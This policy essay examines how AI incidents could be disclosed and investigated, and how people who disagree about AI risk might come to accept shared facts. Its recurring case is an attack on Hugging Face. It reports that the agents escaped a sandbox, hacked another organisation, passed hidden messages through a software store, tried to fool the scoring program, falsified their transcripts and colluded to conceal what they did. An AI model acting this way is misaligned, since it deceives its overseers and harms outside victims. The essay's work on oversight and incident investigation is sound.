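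A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company had a serious incident last year. If companies disclose 30 percent of such incidents, silence should lower her estimate only to 41 percent. If a law with real penalties made companies disclose 95 percent, silence would lower it to 5 percent. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. By September, reports had also linked Meta's agents to an attack on another organisation.

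### Invited outsiders

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

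The study documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or faking results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these came from public documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests. We can't tell from this number how often agents misbehave, or which company's agents misbehave most, because companies chose which incidents to report and nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

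The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without METR telling the public. If six companies joined such a study and the two with the worst results withdrew, the report could describe the other four accurately and still mislead readers about the industry.

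METR disclosed that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said one reason for these compromises was its need for good relationships with companies, a reason it also gave in its later report on the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders' access has since improved. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of access because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work, but the attack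 on Hugging Face supports the argument, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Better access for investigators doesn't guarantee that the public will see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This time METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

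METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So an invited reviewer can criticise a company, though readers who can't see the evidence will struggle to judge which of them is right.

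### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log serious incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. The first covers the behaviour: which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the models' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers causes, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

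Investigators need to establish why a model did something harmful, because the act alone doesn't show the cause and the right fix depends on it. In the hospital example, the agent that deleted the backups might have mistaken them for spare copies, in which case the hospital would need better labels. Or it might have identified them correctly and deleted them anyway, solely to speed up the database, in which case the hospital would need a different model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations.

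METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the situation, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR thought such an investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower reviews could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a narrower review, since the investigators couldn't run the main model or examine its training.

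### What companies must report by law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
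| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

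These deadlines apply only if the law covers the incident. Arnold and Llerena (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026) point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

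KQED attributed the gap to California's law excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk of catastrophe would be hardest to establish. They wrote in July, before outside investigators reported that agents had tried to fool the scoring program and falsified parts of their transcripts. Even so, California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

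Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company may need an investigation to find out whether deception occurred, even though reports are meant to start investigations. They would have companies report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or a failure of safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. Since these laws require little more than a date and a short summary, a wider duty would add little work for companies.

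A wider duty to report could also have given earlier warning of the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents using a software store as a message board. If the law had required a report on that discovery, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, during the weekend of the attack. An official who received the report might have done nothing with it, but could have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

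OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation after such a report. The European Commission can choose to demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

The US has no comparable federal law. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. In September, OpenAI had set itself disclosure deadlines, but these are also voluntary, so OpenAI decides whether an incident falls under them.

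### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

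The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, and aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage. But it has only a few hundred employees, who can't know every aircraft in detail, so it relies on a "party system". It invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to lend it technical staff. Lawyers and insurers aren't allowed to take part. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part automatically.

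The parties' staff work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. An engineer from the engine maker might help take apart the engine and record its condition. She sees the facts her group collects, and her company can submit its own view of the cause. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties, and the board members vote on the probable cause.

The NTSB also controls what parties disclose during an investigation. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. When Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters that June, the NTSB stopped sharing its findings with the company and barred it from asking questions at the public hearing. Boeing still had to answer subpoenas. OpenAI, by contrast, could redact its outside investigators' report.

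The NTSB may find that the probable cause of an accident was a pilot's mistake or a manufacturer's poor design, but it does not decide who is legally liable. Federal law bars the board's report from lawsuits for damages, though courts can generally admit its investigators' factual reports. The NTSB also can't fine anyone or order a design change. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules. Companies have less reason to hide things from investigators who can't fine them or find them liable.

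The party system still has a conflict of interest, because the company that understands a part best may also face lawsuits over it. The risk is greatest when only one party understands the evidence. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned about this conflict and advised the NTSB to make more use of outside experts.

### Would the same model work for AI?

In a *Guardian* article in September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their proposal. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could investigate only after defined events, would have to keep to the incident, and would take priority over other agencies so that they didn't duplicate its work. Confidential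 information would have legal protection.

Such a body could have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests in July after several warnings. The body's engineers would have worked with Hugging Face's staff as well as OpenAI's.

But the job would be harder for AI than for aviation, because people notice when an airliner crashes, whereas an AI agent can break into a server without anyone outside the company knowing. A board that waited for visible disasters would have missed the messages on DseWiki, so an AI board would depend on reporting laws, whistleblowers and people who search for signs of trouble.

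Parties to a crash investigation can often check one another. An airline that suspects a faulty engine has good reason to question the engine maker's account. In an AI incident, one company may own the model, the test, the monitoring system and all the logs. Hugging Face had its own records, but when agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own network, there was no second company with records to compare. A board could partly make up for this by borrowing engineers from a rival developer, though OpenAI would object to showing them its systems.

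Aviation investigators can also draw on a mature science. They know, for instance, what metal fatigue looks like under a microscope. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so she wants outsiders to generate new evidence instead of auditing those claims. A board with subpoena power but no research staff could collect every log and still not know why a model behaved as it did.

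Breaking into another company's computers may also be a federal crime. When a plane crash appears deliberate, the FBI takes over from the NTSB, which gives witnesses good reason to say less. Congress would have to decide how an AI board and criminal investigators should share a case in which no person intended the break-in but someone may have been reckless.

The US National Transportation Safety Board often takes more than a year to finish an accident report, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model involved. But the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and an AI incident board could do the same. AI investigators could also test a model in the same situation many times, which crash investigators can't do with a pilot who has died. To do this, they would need the power to make a company preserve the model, just as an airline must preserve wreckage.

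### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person willing to report an incident that a company wants to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, told the Senate that he had resigned partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). When he left in 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this condition after journalists reported it.

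SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager, and requires the developers to provide an anonymous way to report internally. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software store and notices agents leaving messages there might not be covered, even though she would be among the first to know. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

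A whistleblower may have seen only part of what happened or have a grievance against her employer, so her account needs to be checked against other evidence. A journalist can ask the company to comment but can't compel it to hand over its logs, as an investigator with subpoena power can.

### When the government keeps the secrets

Official investigators won't create shared knowledge if they don't publish their findings. Companies must report incidents to the state under SB 53, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws even restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of internal AI use with other governments that could act on them.

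The US administration is also not publishing the framework it announced for evaluating the most capable AI models, the AI Safety Newsletter reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows that this was still its position in early November.

Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a pass means, because the public hears the same announcement however many unsafe models the test lets through. In the earlier example, only 30 percent of unsafe models passed, so a pass lowered a regulator's estimate of the probability that a model was unsafe from 20 to 7 percent. If 80 percent of them had passed, she should have lowered it only to about 17 percent.

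Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions from developers and criminals. Those reasons don't apply to the kinds of danger tested, the number of attempts, the passing score or what happens when a model fails. The government could publish these and let outside experts with security clearance inspect the rest.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies can fairly object that investigators would see valuable secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In that assessment, much of the evidence about risk was also a commercial secret, because a method that speeds up research would help any rival. A board could read such evidence in confidence and publish its conclusions, and the technical methods described earlier could limit what information leaves the company.

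Readers would then have to trust the board. Cotra therefore wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. She admits that her own team did not publish the prompts it gave its analysis agents. Where evidence has to stay secret, a table like METR's, which lists what it could and couldn't discuss, seems a sensible minimum.

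Even careful publication can reveal more than investigators intend. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, so while investigating the crash of UPS Flight 2976 it published spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. People used AI to turn the pictures back into audio and shared it. The NTSB then suspended public access to its investigation files, according to the OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026). Transcripts of an AI attack could similarly help someone repeat it, even if investigators removed the passwords.

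Each outside body with access to a powerful model is also another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole a key from METR in 2026 that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a reason to let investigators work on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, and to have one well-protected board instead of a dozen agencies with copies of the same files.

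### Capture and scarce expertise

An investigator may come to serve the industry it investigates. METR depends on companies' goodwill, and a government board might hire people who hope to work for those companies later. Outside evaluators also face the opposite accusation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. A legislator who suspects both kinds of bias can't correct for them by assuming that an evaluator's reports all err in the same direction.

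A board with subpoena power would have one less reason to be lenient, because it wouldn't need a company's permission to see its records in future investigations. Appointing members from both political parties, giving them fixed terms and banning them from industry jobs for some years after they leave would help reduce other pressures to be lenient. The board could still make bad judgements, so it should publish dissenting opinions and enough evidence for outsiders to challenge the majority.

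Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them very well. A new board couldn't match those salaries, but it wouldn't need hundreds of specialists if it investigated only the worst incidents. It could borrow engineers from companies through a party system and hire groups such as METR, which secured about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. The borrowed engineers should explain the systems and help collect facts, but the board's own staff should write the conclusions.

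### Would companies disclose less?

A company that expects a subpoena each time it reports an incident may report fewer incidents or avoid looking for them. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One monitors its agents closely, finds 16 and reports them all, while the other finds and reports four. If officials investigate whoever reports most, they will punish the more careful company. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in laws that require companies to report risk assessment results but set no minimum standard for the assessments, because a company could avoid reporting risks by assessing them badly.

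Voluntary disclosure can work well when someone else also knows what happened. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published reports on the same day. Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that each was open because it knew the other would publish. That may be right, but this case is a poor model for incidents with no outside victim, or whose victim hasn't noticed.

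A law can reduce the incentive to avoid finding incidents by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Aviation has a similar scheme, which since 1976 has let pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots can't use the scheme to avoid responsibility for a crash or a crime, because NASA passes those reports to the authorities.

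## Can people who disagree about AI risk come to accept the same facts?

A good investigation can establish what happened and still leave people arguing about what it means. By the end of August 2026, the public had two long reports on the attack on Hugging Face, one from OpenAI and one from outside researchers. Some people saw the attack as a warning that humans could lose control of AI, while others saw it as an ordinary security failure or as publicity for OpenAI.

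### Three readings of the Hugging Face attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes what alarmed her, including how many agents took part and how hard they tried to disguise their actions. Some had volunteered to end their own runs early to help the group. Cotra thought that another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which later, more capable models might join. She had read the agents' transcripts, so she has good grounds for describing their behaviour. Her estimate of how close the incident came to a takeover is a forecast, and other people can accept her description without agreeing with that estimate.

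The computer scientist Cal Newport argued for the second reading before the August reports came out. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he found it unsurprising that a model hacked something, because ExploitGym exists to test hacking. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness", citing *Financial Times* reports that the company had received warnings of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, similarly wrote that the model did what it was told "in ways nobody anticipated". The security site WeLiveSecurity called the incident a human failure to control AI agents.

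People who saw the episode as publicity pointed to how OpenAI announced the attack. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed a computer crime, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* adds that most national media adopted the framing in OpenAI's press release, which made the models look powerful and the company responsible.

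OpenAI very probably didn't stage the attack, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in and disclosed it before either company knew who was responsible. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also argues that OpenAI wouldn't invent an incident that made it pause training. That argument depends on the word of Sam Altman, who announced the pause. The blogger promised to "eat crow" if the company had another reason for the pause.

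A milder version of the publicity theory, that OpenAI presented a real failure in a flattering way, is much more plausible. Hugging Face did something similar. It benefits when people use freely downloadable models, and its chief executive shared posts crediting one with a "heroic stand" against the attack, though the model had only analysed the logs afterwards.

These readings combine several disagreements, which need different kinds of evidence:

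| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI stage the attack? | What happened | Both companies' records |
| Did agents know they were exceeding their task? | What happened | The agents' written reasoning |
| Had OpenAI trained the models involved to behave safely? | What happened | OpenAI's training records |
| Did the agents "go rogue"? | Mostly the meaning of a word | An agreed definition |
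| Will later agents escape human control? | A forecast | Later events |
| Should companies slow down? | A forecast and a value judgement | Partly later events |

Two experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed mainly about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it had "not gone rogue" because it was doing a task and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called it rogue in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither thought it had developed malicious goals of its own.

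The August reports settled some questions. Platformer acknowledged that it had been wrong to say the agents wanted an answer key. The agents' written reasoning also undermined the claim that they simply did what they were told. But OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed supported Newport's charge of sloppiness. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* recognises that the first two readings are compatible, since the models acted with considerable autonomy and OpenAI's security failed to contain them.

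Some conclusions went beyond the evidence in both directions. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned people worried about AI against saying that the attack proved current safety training doesn't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any such training. The outside investigators couldn't settle this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the models' training from their investigation.

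According to Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen found the limited damage reassuring. Astral Codex Ten compared this to a patient who learns he has cancer and takes comfort in having only a mild cough. The first AI attack may be mild even if later ones will be much more destructive. Suppose the chance of a mild first attack is 80 percent if the danger is growing and 95 percent if it isn't. A mild first attack is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger isn't growing, so it gives very little reason for comfort.

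### Why the same evidence can leave people far apart

People who start with different estimates can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. They then see several independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't:

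| Pieces of evidence | First person's estimate | Second person's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.1% |
| One | 71% | 1% |
| Two | 96% | 9% |
| Three | 99.6% | 50% |
| Four | 99.96% | 91% |

The first two pieces of evidence widen the gap between the two people's estimates in percentage points, even though the second person's estimate has risen ninetyfold. An observer might think she was being stubborn. Their estimates eventually converge, but few events in AI provide evidence this strong, and even fewer of those are independent of one another.

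They may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Newport expected a poorly contained hacking system to attack the wrong target whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, so for him the attack on Hugging Face has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. The agents' cooperation and attempts at concealment surprised Cotra, so she gave the attack a much higher ratio.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical starting probabilities must end up with the same estimate once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. But the paper notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. It can also be hard to establish that everyone has reported an honest estimate.

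Most people get their evidence about AI from others, so they also need to trust some of the same sources. C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways this can fail. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views, perhaps because all their friends read the same websites. In an echo chamber, people may often hear other views but have already learned to distrust anyone who holds them.

An engineer who has read only security news about the Hugging Face attack may be in a bubble, and showing her quotations from the agents' reasoning could change her mind. Someone in an echo chamber, who believes that everyone studying AI risk is paid to frighten the public, will take the same quotations as further proof of this. More exposure to the other side may then deepen that person's distrust.

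Theories about motives make it easy to dismiss a warning without examining the evidence. *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as "fearmongering" and suggested that they helped technology companies by weakening the case for regulation. After the August reports, according to Platformer, investors complained that talk of a slowdown was an attempt by leading companies to get regulation that would favour them. The two theories contradict each other about what the companies want, but either one gives people a reason to ignore the warnings. People who take the warnings seriously can dismiss their critics in a similar way. Platformer's earlier article, *A big week for AI denialism*, compares people who called the attack a marketing stunt to climate deniers, which gives its readers a reason to stop listening to them.

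Distrust is sometimes justified, but a group becomes an echo chamber when its members would dismiss anything an outsider said. Nguyen thinks people leave echo chambers mainly by coming to trust someone outside. One of his examples is Derek Black, the child of a white nationalist leader, who left the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting Black to dinner. Governments can't arrange that for millions of people, but they can ask someone a distrustful group already respects to examine the evidence.

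### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work together to test their views. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the usual form, in which they design an experiment to decide which side is right. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had people who disagree about that risk argue and forecast instead.

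It recruited 22 people in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The other 11 were experts who were worried about it. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and made forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

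| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
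| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides hardly converged, and many participants attributed the changes in their forecasts to something other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. They agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon afterwards it would displace humans, how likely it was to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

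More general habits of thought lay behind these differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that long theoretical arguments were much use for predicting the future. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent humans arrived. It's hard to see how any fact about a current AI model would show either group that its starting point was wrong.

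The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Answering this question would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, so research that reassured one group might not reassure the other.

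Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Being influenced by peers can be reasonable, since a respected colleague may have noticed something important. It can also stop a whole group from changing its view if each member waits for the others to change first.

The study was small, and most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them. The project therefore can't show how far two groups of AI researchers, or two political parties, would converge.

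Later work has not shown which side to trust. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that might not have shown whose forecasts for the rest of the century to trust, since predicting the next three years is a different task.

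The institute now also runs a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The institute corrected its presentation of one survey question after an outside blogger explained the mistake. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the panel again answered a question from the first survey. If the institute asks it once more, the answers could show whether the Hugging Face attack brought forecasters closer together.

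Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had modest success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part in one said that someone had updated a belief, 24 percent said no one had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but some learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Even that much would help a legislator see which parts of a dispute about AI risk both sides had stopped contesting.

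### How scientific panels record disagreement

Governments often want one document that summarises what scientists know. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to this for AI. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and its reviewers included representatives of many governments, campaign groups, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. China is listed among the countries that nominated an adviser, but the United States is not, which may make the report easier for some American politicians to ignore.

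The report by Bengio and colleagues deals with disagreement by describing the evidence for different views instead of asking contributors to vote. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any particular contributor or government. This let people with very different opinions work on it, but it also means that readers can't tell how many contributors accept a given sentence.

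In July 2026 a related group looked for research priorities that everyone could endorse. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a high level of agreement on which safety research matters most, such as work on tests that remain valid when a model detects that it is being tested. Contributors did not have to agree on how large the risks are. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can want better tests to help prevent it, and someone who thinks it very unlikely can want the same tests to show that it isn't coming.

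The United Nations created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to summarise research without recommending policies. A UN body may be more acceptable to countries that distrust both American companies and the American government. But Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wrote that the panel's exact function was still unclear and that a speech by President Trump at the UN had raised doubts about its future.

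Bommasani argues that no existing body tries to form a scientific consensus on AI policy rather than just summarise the evidence. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to do this. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion. If they can't, they can set out alternative interpretations, attach dissenting comments, and use standard terms for uncertainty, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

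NeurIPS could start with questions that depend mostly on technical expertise, such as which safety tests are trustworthy. Bommasani suggests a standing working group and debates, with surveys of researchers before and after each debate. The surveys would show how many people hold each view and whether the arguments changed their minds, which can't be seen from a negotiated statement.

One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists did too, and that opponents can at least agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. Another objection is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which also employ many of its attendees and leaders. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, as they do in peer review. That might satisfy researchers, but a citizen who distrusts AI companies would probably want the working group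 to exclude those companies' employees.

One drawback of consensus is that people find it easiest to agree on the middle of a range. Critics of the IPCC have complained that it played down extreme possibilities for this reason. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent, they might all be willing to sign only a statement that the risk "deserves attention". A legislator would learn more from the five numbers and the reasons for them.

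Even reporting five numbers can hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Someone who reports only a figure in the middle doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the roll and how much from the unseen sides. A panel could separate the dangers that the evidence supports from those it only fails to rule out.

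### Findings that go out of date

By the time a panel agrees on a finding, the finding may no longer be true. Queen and Zou reported in November 2026 that 44 percent of 50 published findings about language models had expired. If that rate is typical and a briefing relies on five such findings, there is about a one in twenty chance that all five still hold.

Much research on language models is already old when it is published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old at publication. In 2026, 69 percent of the publications tested models at least a year old, compared with 16 percent in 2023. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

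Old findings can also become impossible to check. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models in May and June 2026, then tried to reach them again in August. Ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available. A sceptic could read the saved outputs but couldn't repeat the tests on those ten models.

People who read good sources can still disagree if those sources describe different AI models. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In June, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, though for tasks that the model completes only half the time. Two legislators who quoted these numbers to each other might never realise that they were talking about different models.

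*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that claims go out of date at different rates. A ranking of models may change with the next release, while a finding about how students come to trust AI could last for years. It will always be true that an agent once broke into a company, but a claim that no model can do this can suddenly become false.

The paper recommends that researchers name the exact system they tested, date each claim, and add updates alongside the original instead of silently replacing it. A panel could do the same on a web page, marking each finding as current, doubtful or expired. The panel would then save the slow work of building agreement for conclusions that last, such as how to run a fair test, and a smaller team could keep the numbers up to date.

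### Citizens' assemblies

People who distrust experts may be more willing to listen to fellow citizens. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members of the public by lot, usually adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum.

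Abortion was largely a dispute about values. An assembly on AI risk would also have to deal with technical facts that its members couldn't check, and it would depend on which experts the organisers chose. The members might form very different views of the same attack if the organisers invited only Cotra or only Newport. To avoid this, each side could choose some of the witnesses and question the other's. The assembly could then publish one list of facts that no witness disputed and another of points the witnesses disagreed on.

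Random selection matters because people who choose to attend an event may already lean one way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk and debate about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 participants was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers, in a survey that asked a different question, was 5 percent. The attendees' median is weak evidence of what a cross-section of the public would think after hearing both sides.

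An assembly could be most useful on the question of how much risk to accept, which experts have no special authority to answer. The members' votes would be better evidence of public values than a poll of people who had never thought about the question.

### Agreeing in advance what would count

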